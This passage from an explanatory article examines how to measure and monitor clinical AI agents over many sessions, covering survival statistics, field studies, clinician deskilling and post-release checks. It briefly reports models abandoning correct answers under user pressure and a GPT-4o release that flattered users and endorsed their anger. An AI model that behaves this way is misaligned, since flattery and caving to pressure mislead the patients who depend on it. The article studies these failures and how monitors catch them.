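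Two models with the same overall failure rate could therefore need different tests. A five-step test would catch most failures in a model whose failures spike early, but it would miss the late rise in failures in Llama and Devstral.

The assigned character had the largest effect. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at a given step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Seeing the other agents' choices made almost no difference. Without assigned characters, the early spike mostly disappeared, so the falling hazard in the pooled results comes partly from mixing high-risk and low-risk conditions.

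The paper reports a median of 17 steps before eating among the agents that failed. This cannot be right as described, because the average for all runs was only 16.5 steps and 82% of runs lasted to the end, so the failed runs must have averaged fewer than about five steps. Eating early also may not be a failure, since the rules allowed it at any time and an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following instructions. The study shows how to find different patterns of failure over time, but its failure rates don't apply to medical advice.

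Li, Krishnan and Padman used an event closer to a clinical error, the model's first wrong answer. They asked nine models questions from 39 subjects, including medicine, and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The data covered 36,951 turns. Abrupt changes between consecutive user messages were associated with a higher hazard of a wrong answer.

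The paper also concludes that gradual change over a whole conversation protects the model. This is doubtful, because total change grows with every turn, so longer conversations have more of it. The paper also says that the conversations with the most accumulated change failed soonest, which contradicts its conclusion.

A more practical result is a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns. When tested on 140 held-out conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of those that did not fail.

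### Repeating one task and continuing one history

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced the measure *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a patient who asks about a dose needs the first answer to be right.

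If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass³ is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the success rate instead gives 51%. Estimates made this way are slightly too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Testers should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds at another 60% of the time, its average success rate is 80%, but its average pass³ is 61%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published scores too often come from a single run, which makes this calculation impossible.

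Pass^k does not measure reliability over successive sessions. The tester resets everything between attempts, and the formula assumes that earlier attempts do not affect later ones, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In a long relationship, the questions change and the records carry over from one session to the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that even after a reset, attempts may not be fully independent, because they can share hidden conditions such as a prompt template or cached data.

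The point from which the tester restarts also affects the result. Suppose an agent records the invented patient's penicillin allergy in 90% of runs of session 3, and always uses it in session 30 if it is on file. A tester who saves one memory store and repeats session 30 ten times will see ten successes if the store contains the allergy and ten failures if it doesn't. Repeating the whole history ten times also tests the recording step, and the probability that all ten runs succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each patient lives through her history only once, so her chance of safe advice is 90%. The 35% figure matters to a company that serves many patients like her.

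### Separating length from difficulty

Success usually falls as tasks get longer, but longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways too. The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor measure of length, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed step makes a short task look long.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that deliberately varies the length of its tasks. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones under a certain price, for instance, takes eight. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success fell as tasks grew longer in all four settings, most steeply with the robot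 arms.

| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

The percentages and their reported spread are consistent with nine tasks per level and three attempts at each, so they are rough. The fall is still far steeper than repetition alone would explain. If the longest tasks were just four of the shortest in a row, with independent errors, GPT-5-mini would succeed 74% of the time. Combining tasks also requires the agent to plan their order and check that one does not undo another, so HORIZON measures the effects of length and complexity together. For websites and operating systems, HORIZON also started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make any later version of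 the tasks look harder.

Zhao isolated length more cleanly with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one. The same steps were harder in the longer task, which also undermines attempts to estimate an agent's hazard at each step from its success on tasks of different lengths.

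In a follow-up that split the effect into parts, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the lists stayed the same, asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little difference. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss.

A medical test could separate the effects of conversation length and question difficulty by varying them independently. The tester would ask the same question after 5 sessions and after 30, with the same relevant facts and different amounts of other conversation. At both points, some questions would need one stored fact and others three. A fall in accuracy on the same question between sessions 5 and 30 would measure the effect of length, and the gap between one-fact and three-fact questions at the same session would measure the effect of difficulty. MedGraph did part of this by asking 105 unchanging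 questions at two points in a patient's history.

### Why 3,000 sessions can count as 440

Sessions with the same patient tend to resemble one another, and the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how closely. It is 0 if sessions with one patient are no more alike than sessions with different patients, and 1 if all of a patient's sessions have the same result. With m sessions per patient, the *design effect* is

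design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would provide the same information. For 100 patients with 30 sessions each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 sessions provide as much information as about 440 independent ones. The margin of error is 2.6 times as wide as it would be if all 3,000 sessions were independent. The day-by-day significance tests for HealthJev did not account for the design effect.

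Adding sessions per patient soon does little to make the average more precise. With 100 patients and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between sessions from the same patient, even an unlimited number of sessions would give no more precision than 500 independent ones. Spreading 3,000 sessions over 200 patients would give the precision of about 790. A precise average therefore requires more patients, though long histories are still necessary for finding late failures.

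Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the same problem with repeated runs. They simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty, with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, while a calculation that accounted for the grouping of attempts by task gave 0.073, about 2.9 times as large. More attempts at the same 20 tasks make the estimate of each task's success rate more precise, but they provide no information about tasks outside the test.

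*Mixed-effects models* build this grouping into the analysis. They give each patient a personal level of risk and estimate the effects that all patients share. A simple version for the hazard in session t with patient i is

ln[hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))] = α + βt + uᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. On the right, α sets the general level of risk, β is the change with each session, and uᵢ is how far patient i's risk is above or below the usual level. Analysts usually assume that these differences follow a bell curve and estimate its width. When a patient has few sessions, the model pulls her estimate towards the average, so one bad session does not mark her as high-risk.

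In the example with two halves, a model without uᵢ would wrongly show the risk falling over time. Including uᵢ can correct this if the data contain several outcomes per patient, from repeated runs or from errors after the first. With only one first failure per patient, it is hard to tell a risky patient from an unlucky one. A bell curve for uᵢ would also describe two sharply separate groups poorly, so testers should check whether the result changes under a different distribution.

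### When nobody has observed any harm

A test with no harmful replies does not show that the risk is zero. According to the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the risk p at which a run of n harmless trials would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 independent sessions pass without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.1% per session. If those sessions come from 100 patients and are equivalent to only about 440 independent ones, the limit is roughly 0.7%, though this figure is approximate because ρ may differ between rare harms and ordinary errors. Counting patients instead of sessions avoids this problem. If none of 100 independent patients came to harm over 30 sessions each, the true share of patients harmed over that many sessions could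 still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 people among a million similar users.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every harm. If an automated judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles. Showing with the same confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without harm.

### Patients who quit

Patients often stop using an agent because of how well or badly it has served them. Suppose 50 patients get good advice in 95% of sessions and another 50 get it in 75%, for an average of 85%. If 40 patients in the second group stop using the agent, the average for those who remain rises to about 92%, although the agent has not improved. If patients instead leave because they have recovered, the remaining patients are sicker and the agent may seem to be getting worse.

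The Kaplan–Meier method cannot correct this, because it assumes that people who leave have the same risk as those who stay. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend treating a run as censored only if it stopped for a reason unrelated to the risk of failure, such as a fixed budget limit. They count completion as a separate outcome, because an agent that has completed its task can no longer fail. A clinical study could likewise record recovery, death and quitting in frustration as separate outcomes.

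A tester can also calculate how much the missing patients could change the estimate. In the example where 41 of 100 patients left early, survival to session 3 would be 86% if none of them had later had a failure, and 45% if all of them had. The estimate of 81% is near the top of that range. Following up even a small random sample of the people who quit would narrow the range. Dropout can also distort simulated studies. In the therapy simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, an average over later sessions would have left out the deliberately harmful agent, because all its patients had quit.

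### Projected figures that look like measurements

In a table of projected results, Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift lowers the success rate of teams of AI agents by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. The results come from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled how systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 might behave and used the simulation's own settings to decide which results were correct. The drop therefore depends on Rath's assumptions about drift.

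Other parts of the paper read as if he had observed real systems. In the limitations section he writes that "our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and that the longest observation windows span 18 months, but in the methods section he describes those windows as simulated periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months. The p-values below 0.001 do not make the figures more credible as evidence about real agents, because anyone can lower a p-value by simulating more workflows.

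The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classifies the workflows as stable or drifting with an index that includes the rate of human intervention, then reports that the drifting workflows need three times as much human intervention. His list of things to track, such as changes in which tools an agent uses, may still be useful for designing a study. But the 42% is a hypothesis about how agents might decline, and testing it would require running real agents for hundreds of interactions and scoring what they do.

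## What studies with real patients have measured

*User Engagement with A Multimodal Conversational Agent* (Colakoglu, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed two years of records from Albert, a Turkish health assistant, but did not follow any user for two years. Albert runs on older software that matches each request to a list of known intents. Of its 24,537 users, 58% had only one session. Use peaked in the first week and declined after ten days. Even users aged 60 or older, who came back most often, averaged about four sessions.

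How long the same people kept using an agent is more informative than the dates of the study. Studies also differ in what they measure. Some rate the conversation, others record behaviour such as taking tablets, and a few measure health itself, such as symptoms of depression. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the next, since a patient can enjoy a conversation in which the agent tells her the wrong dose.

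### Memory across phone calls

Hippocratic AI, an American company, makes a voice agent that talks by phone with people who have chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,415 of its calls from between May 2024 and March 2025. The calls were with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72.

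After each call, a language model reads the transcript and updates the patient's stored memories, overwriting entries that have changed, deleting outdated ones and adding new ones. At the next call, the harness puts all of the patient's memories into the context window, and the model decides which to mention. There is no retrieval step, so the design resembles the self-managed notebook in AgingBench, where the number of facts lost depended heavily on which model kept the notes.

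Calls averaged 15.5 minutes, and each additional memory the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 2.91). Memory use was not significantly associated with patients' rating of the call or their willingness to recommend the service.

These data contain very little repeated contact. Patients had 1.05 calls on average and never more than four, and the agent used a memory in only 250 calls, or 5.7%. The agent has no memories to use in a first call, so the study largely compares first calls with later ones. Later calls cover different topics and include only patients willing to talk to the agent again. The 4,415 calls came from 4,189 patients, so at most 226 can be repeat calls, yet 250 used a memory. Either some patients had earlier calls outside the dataset or one of the counts is wrong.

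The causation may also be reversed, because a longer call gives the agent more chances to mention a memory. If a patient hangs up after a minute, the agent has little chance to mention any. Among completed calls, the association shrank to 0.54 minutes per memory. Sanz Ausin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because calls with more memories were longer even among the 250 that used at least one. But reverse causation could also explain that pattern, since a half-hour call gives the agent more chances to mention a fifth memory than a ten-minute call does. The paper's estimate for those 250 calls is also misprinted or miscalculated, because 1.83 minutes lies outside its reported confidence interval of 3.14 to 5.73.

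The satisfaction result is also weak evidence. The agent itself asked for the ratings, and only at the end of completed calls, about half of the total. The average rating was 8.79 out of 10, which left little room for improvement.

The study's authors work for Hippocratic AI and describe longer calls as a sign of engagement. But a call may also run long because the patient is correcting something the agent remembered wrongly, and the researchers could not check whether the memories were accurate or relevant. They suggest a randomized trial in which the agent has its memories in calls with some patients but not others. This would show whether memory lengthens calls, but the trial would also have to measure something like blood pressure or missed doses to show whether memory helps patients.

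### Whether a voice assistant delivers the intended programme

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether their agent, ARC, did what its designers intended, which most user studies do not check. ARC runs on GPT-4o and leads older adults through short spoken sessions on mood, memory, exercise and social life. After each session, a model writes a summary for use in later ones.

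Eighty people aged 65 to 80, recruited online, used ARC in two sessions a day for three days. They were not patients with a particular illness, and the study did not measure health. The analysis excludes another 18 people who enrolled but either did not finish or had audio problems.

The researchers borrowed the idea of *fidelity* from trials of psychotherapy, where a disappointing result can mean that the therapy doesn't work or that the therapist never delivered it. They used three measures for each session:

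- the share of the session's required steps that ARC carried out
- the share of the required evidence-based components it delivered, such as drawing out the person's own reasons for change
- the share of ARC's turns that departed from the session's protocol, which they call drift.

Drift in this sense is judged one turn at a time and need not grow over time. For example, giving advice in a session meant only for assessment would count. GPT-5.4-mini labelled 449 sessions from the 80 participants, using a coding manual and worked examples from human annotators.

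| Session | Day | Required steps delivered | Evidence-based components delivered | Turns off protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health check-in | 1 | 94.3% | 90.9% | 7.9% |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 1 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 11.5% |
| Physical wellness | 2 | 69.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 2 | 68.1% | 80.4% | 11.4% |
| Social wellness | 3 | 72.6% | 59.0% | 5.2% |
| Exploring your past | 3 | 89.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |

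ARC was good at asking a set of questions and inviting people to reminisce. It was much worse at coaching, where it had to explore someone's motives and help them make a plan. In the physical wellness sessions, it left out nearly half of the components meant to make them effective. These omissions are easy to miss because a conversation can sound sensible without the missing components.

Off-protocol turns were also more common later in most types of session. In physical wellness sessions, they rose from 3% in the first tenth to 38% about two thirds of the way through. Viranda and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically, and later parts of a session may involve harder tasks. The data also cannot show whether ARC got worse from day to day, because each participant did each type of session only once.

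The drift figures come from a model whose labels are unreliable. Human annotators reviewed 12 sessions without seeing the model's labels and found 30 off-protocol turns. The model had flagged 15 of these and no others. If it missed half of all such turns, the true overall rate would be about 21% instead of the reported 10.5%. But in another set of 36 sessions, the average drift rate was slightly higher in the model's labels than in the human ones, and the two sets of labels agreed poorly on which sessions had drifted most, so doubling the published rates would not be a safe correction. The model was more accurate at detecting whether a required component was present, agreeing with the annotators in 88% of cases in the 12 sessions, so the evidence on omissions is stronger than the evidence on drift.

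Participants could not have supplied this information themselves. On average, they rated ARC's tailoring to their health, abilities and preferences between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, yet its replies were barely closer in meaning to a participant's own profile than to other participants' profiles. This measure of similarity is crude and would miss a change of pace or tone, but the result suggests that patients' impressions are an unreliable way to judge whether an agent has remembered them.

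### One supervised conversation before a clinic visit

Google's AMIE has also talked to real patients, though only once each. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted by text with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live, could stop it, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient. The doctor seeing the patient received the transcript and a summary.

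One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 went on to the appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and among its first three in 73. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors', or in how appropriate and safe their plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

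The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 chats, but by the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. A supervisor spoke to the patient three times, twice to clarify symptoms or when to seek emergency care and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The patients were a selected group. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, required a computer, and drew younger people than the clinic usually sees.

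AMIE's measured diagnostic accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because AMIE could influence the final diagnoses used to score it. Most doctors who returned a survey had read the transcript, with AMIE's suggestions, before seeing the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the other 46, although cases that need no test may also be easier. The comparison with the doctors is also complicated, because they had AMIE's notes as well as their own examination, while AMIE had only the chat.

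The study is good evidence that AMIE can take a useful history from real patients when a physician is watching. It provides no evidence on continuity, because AMIE spoke with each patient only once. The review at eight weeks followed the illness, but AMIE had no further part in the care. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better because of the chat. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow, so even this short study tested two versions of AMIE.

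### Randomized trials and longer follow-up

A randomized trial can show whether an agent changes behaviour or health, because chance alone decides who gets it. There are many trials of health chatbots, but reviews often combine language-model agents with older systems. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health, lists Woebot among the first generative therapy systems, although Woebot's early versions mostly used replies that people had written in advance. Results from scripted systems are poor evidence about agents that compose their own replies, because a fixed script cannot make up a dose, gradually give in to a patient, or respond to something its writers did not foresee.

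*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, found positive results in 19 of 22 studies of conversational or adaptive AI. A simple count like this can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how large or long each study was. One of the 19 was a two-week trial of Woebot with 70 people.

For chronic disease, the most relevant pooled results concern medication adherence. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* combined six randomized trials whose control groups received standard care. It measured the effect in standard deviations to compare trials that used different scales.

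| Trials | Number | Effect on adherence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 0.69 | 0.17 to 1.22 |
| Shorter than 6 months | 2 | 1.23 | 0.98 to 1.49 |
| 6 months or longer | 4 | 0.45 | −0.10 to 1.00 |

The benefit was smaller in the longer trials and no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with a chatbot's effect wearing off but doesn't prove that it does, because the short and long trials tested different chatbots on different patients. Results also varied widely among the four long trials, so their average describes none of them well. To show that an effect fades, researchers would have to measure the same patients at several points, for example after one, six and twelve months.

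A few studies have followed people that long without a control group. *Long-term lifestyle monitoring adherence in patients after cardiac intervention* followed 100 heart patients for a year, and 43 dropped out. The median patient kept to the chatbot's schedule 64% of the time in the first quarter and 54% in the last. The figures for the 57 who completed the year were nearly the same, so dropout does not explain the decline. Adherence over the year was higher for a health watch (81%) than for the chatbot (61%), probably because wearing a watch takes less effort than answering questions.

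A 43% dropout rate is typical of apps that treat chronic disease, according to the pooled figure cited in *From Prediction to Interaction*. An older diet and exercise coach built on IBM's Watson kept 90% of its 81 users for 12 weeks. They lost 1.3 kilograms on average, according to *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, but there was no control group, and the review adds that larger controlled studies have been less encouraging.

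Trials of language-model agents are newer and have focused mainly on mental health. In the best-known one, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to use Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, for a month or to join a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of the chatbot's replies and contacted patients when one was inappropriate. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with human supervision.

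A waiting list is also easy to outperform, since people who receive nothing may be disappointed and those who receive something expect to improve. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design is more informative because the ChatGPT group lets researchers separate the effect of a therapy programme from that of talking to any capable chatbot.

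*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found a moderate reduction in depression (0.40 standard deviations). Pooling eight studies with 1,161 participants, it found practically no effect on anxiety (0.03). Chatbots may be better at getting depressed people to do things than at getting anxious people to face their fears. Reassurance may also contribute, since it can prolong anxiety and was the most common failure in Cheng and colleagues' simulated conversations. Neither explanation can be tested with the pooled figures.

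In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of an agent from Limbic, the company where several of them work. Sanz Ausin and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, say that people with the agent had 2.4 times as many sessions as the comparison group, and that the sessions were 3.8 times as long. Both figures measure use, and more use does not necessarily mean that patients felt better.

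*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* randomized 2,202 people in China, of whom only 89 dropped out. Both groups used the chatbot, but only one also took an online course. There was no usual-care group because of a shortage of doctors. The main outcome was people's awareness of their health needs. The trial can therefore show what the course added, but not whether the chatbot improved anyone's health.

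Studies without a control group have a further problem in mental health, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst and often improve anyway. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed users of the language-model chatbot Clare over four and eight weeks. The 527 initial participants had sought out the chatbot themselves and were highly distressed, so many would probably have felt better two months later without it.

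### Clinicians' performance when AI is switched off

Long-term use of AI may change the people who work with it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The studies examine how well clinicians work without the AI once they are used to having it. The software is an image detector, not an agent, but the same question applies to agents.

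*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

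The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Every centre in the study used AI at some point, so there was no comparison group, and something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For instance, the patients in the second period were somewhat younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination stayed the same. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which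 would be easier to reverse.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

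They also pointed out that trials usually measure the benefit of AI by comparing examinations with and without it. If doctors perform worse without AI because they have become used to it, the AI will appear more helpful than it is.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since run a stronger test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

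| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The analysis adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

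Both studies may be right. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. More than a year passed between their first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also performed fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed.

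*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A commentary on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The evidence for a general loss of skill is weak, but strong enough to justify checking for one wherever AI becomes routine.

Taking a history would probably be the skill most at risk from a conversational agent. Doctors in the AMIE clinic study reported that the transcript moved their visits from gathering information towards verifying it. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had read the transcript, the doctor thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Relying on the transcript saves time if it is complete, but a doctor who has stopped asking about allergies will not notice that the agent didn't ask about them either.

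### Patients' reliance on an agent

Reliance is not harmful in itself. People with diabetes are better off for relying on glucose meters. Reliance becomes dangerous when a patient stops doing something that would have caught the agent's mistakes. The invented patient might stop mentioning her penicillin allergy to dentists and pharmacists because she assumes the app keeps track of it.

Satisfaction and frequency of use cannot distinguish a patient who benefits from an agent from one who depends on it too much, because both may use it every day and rate it highly. In the AMIE clinic study, patients' attitudes towards AI became more positive after the chat and were still more positive after the visit to the doctor. That could be justified confidence or the beginning of overreliance. The physicians who supervised the chats warned that patients and clinicians might rely on the agent too much,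 and that it might validate health anxiety too readily. The study could not test either concern because each patient had only one conversation with the agent.

The Norwegian design would also suit patients. Researchers could record how reliably patients take their medicines, notice warning signs and contact a doctor before they get an agent, while they use it, and during a few weeks without it. A second group that never had the agent would show how much patients learn from living with their illness. If the first group did worse during the pause than before it had the agent, and the second group did not get worse over the same period, that would be evidence of harmful dependence. Patients would need another source of help during the pause, and the researchers would have to record who sought it.

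## Monitoring a clinical agent after release

A test result applies to one version of an agent, one group of patients and the medical knowledge of one date. All of these change after release, and a company that stops testing will either learn of a decline in the agent's performance from its patients or not learn of it at all.

### Why a passed test expires

The people who use an agent after release may differ from those in the tests. A company may test its agent on 60-year-olds with type 2 diabetes and later sign a contract with an employer whose staff include pregnant women with diabetes. Doctors choose different drugs and stricter blood sugar targets for these women.

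Medical advice also changes. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised the label of metformin to have doctors judge kidney function by estimated filtration rate instead of blood creatinine alone. An agent that still followed the old rule would have refused the drug to some patients who could safely take it, and a test with an old answer key would have marked the refusal as correct.

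Many health companies rent their language model from a supplier, which can update it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's automated tests and small user trials had looked good, but it began withdrawing the version three days later. ChatGPT was not a medical product, but a health company would need its own tests to notice a similar change in its supplier's model.

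Stored records also remain in use after the version that wrote them is replaced. The AgingBench experiments showed that a new model can lose facts when it takes over an old notebook. Shen adds that a new model can interpret a goal's conditions differently even when the stored goal is unchanged. For example, if the invented patient's record contains the note "recheck kidneys before next refill", one version might withhold the refill until she has had the test, while the next might only mention the test.

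### A sepsis alarm during Covid-19

One well-documented case of performance declining after release involves a prediction model, not a language-model agent. The University of Michigan's hospital used software from the records company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because of false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, attributed the alerts to changes in the patient population during the pandemic.

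The sepsis model turned a patient's data into a risk score. It held no conversations and kept no notes, so it could not fail in most of the ways an agent can. Staff could also easily see its failure by counting the alerts, but they would have nothing to count if an agent forgot a patient's penicillin allergy.

Comparable evidence about agents is scarce. In a November review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. The lack of documented declines may therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

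### How to watch an agent in use

Monitoring starts before the agent changes, with a fixed set of multi-session histories that the company reruns whenever it alters the model, the prompts, the memory system or the drug database. Software engineers call this *regression testing*. The company should also rerun the histories on a schedule, in case the supplier has changed something without notice.

Each history needs two kinds of run. In one, the new version works through all thirty sessions, which tests what it writes down. In the other, it takes over at session 20 with the old version's records, as it will for existing patients. Shen proposes directly measuring *handoff fidelity*, which is how well information about sources and validity is preserved across such a change.

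An update can fix some failures and introduce others, but the total score shows only the net change. Suppose the old version passes 190 of 200 histories and the new one passes 186. The new version may have fixed four failures and introduced eight, and a clinician should read all eight. Chance could easily produce that split, so the company should repeat the runs before blaming the update. A single confirmed case of a few kinds of failure, such as recommending a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy, should block the release. Clinicians also have to revise the answer key when guidelines change. They have to add histories based on real incidents too, because engineers will gradually tune the agent to any fixed set of tests.

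An agent that passes can then run silently beside clinicians. It receives the same information they do and records what it would recommend, but nobody sees or acts on its answer. This exposes it to the real mix of patients without putting them at risk. If the agent and the clinician disagree, a third person should judge both answers without knowing which is which, since the clinician may be wrong. Silent running cannot test how well the agent questions patients, because only the clinician talks to them.

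Once the agent is talking to patients, clinicians review a random sample of its conversations. They also need each patient's earlier sessions, because the advice about the infected tooth looks sound to anyone who reads only session 30. The company should slip a few invented cases with known errors into the sample to estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. Reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop looking closely, a risk related to the possible loss of skill among doctors who use AI.

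Incident reports cover the conversations that nobody sampled. Patients, pharmacists and doctors can report harm that a reviewer would not see in a transcript, such as a hospital admission two weeks later. But they report only what they notice and connect with the agent, so the number of reports is a poor estimate of the number of harms.

The company needs to set rules for stopping the agent before launch, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The rules should specify which events stop the agent immediately, what error rate sends it back to full human review, and who decides. To roll back a faulty version, the company has to return to the previous model, restore or repair the records that the faulty version wrote, and contact the patients it advised.

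### Pooling the weekly reviews

Suppose reviewers check 50 cases a week and recognise every error. If the agent errs in 1% of cases, they will find at least one error in 40% of weeks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it errs in 3%, they will find at least one in 78% of weeks (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) and none in about one week in five. Reviewers therefore cannot reliably distinguish the two error rates from one week's sample.

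A running total combines the weeks. Each week the reviewers add the number of errors they found, x_t, subtract one, and never let the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 1)

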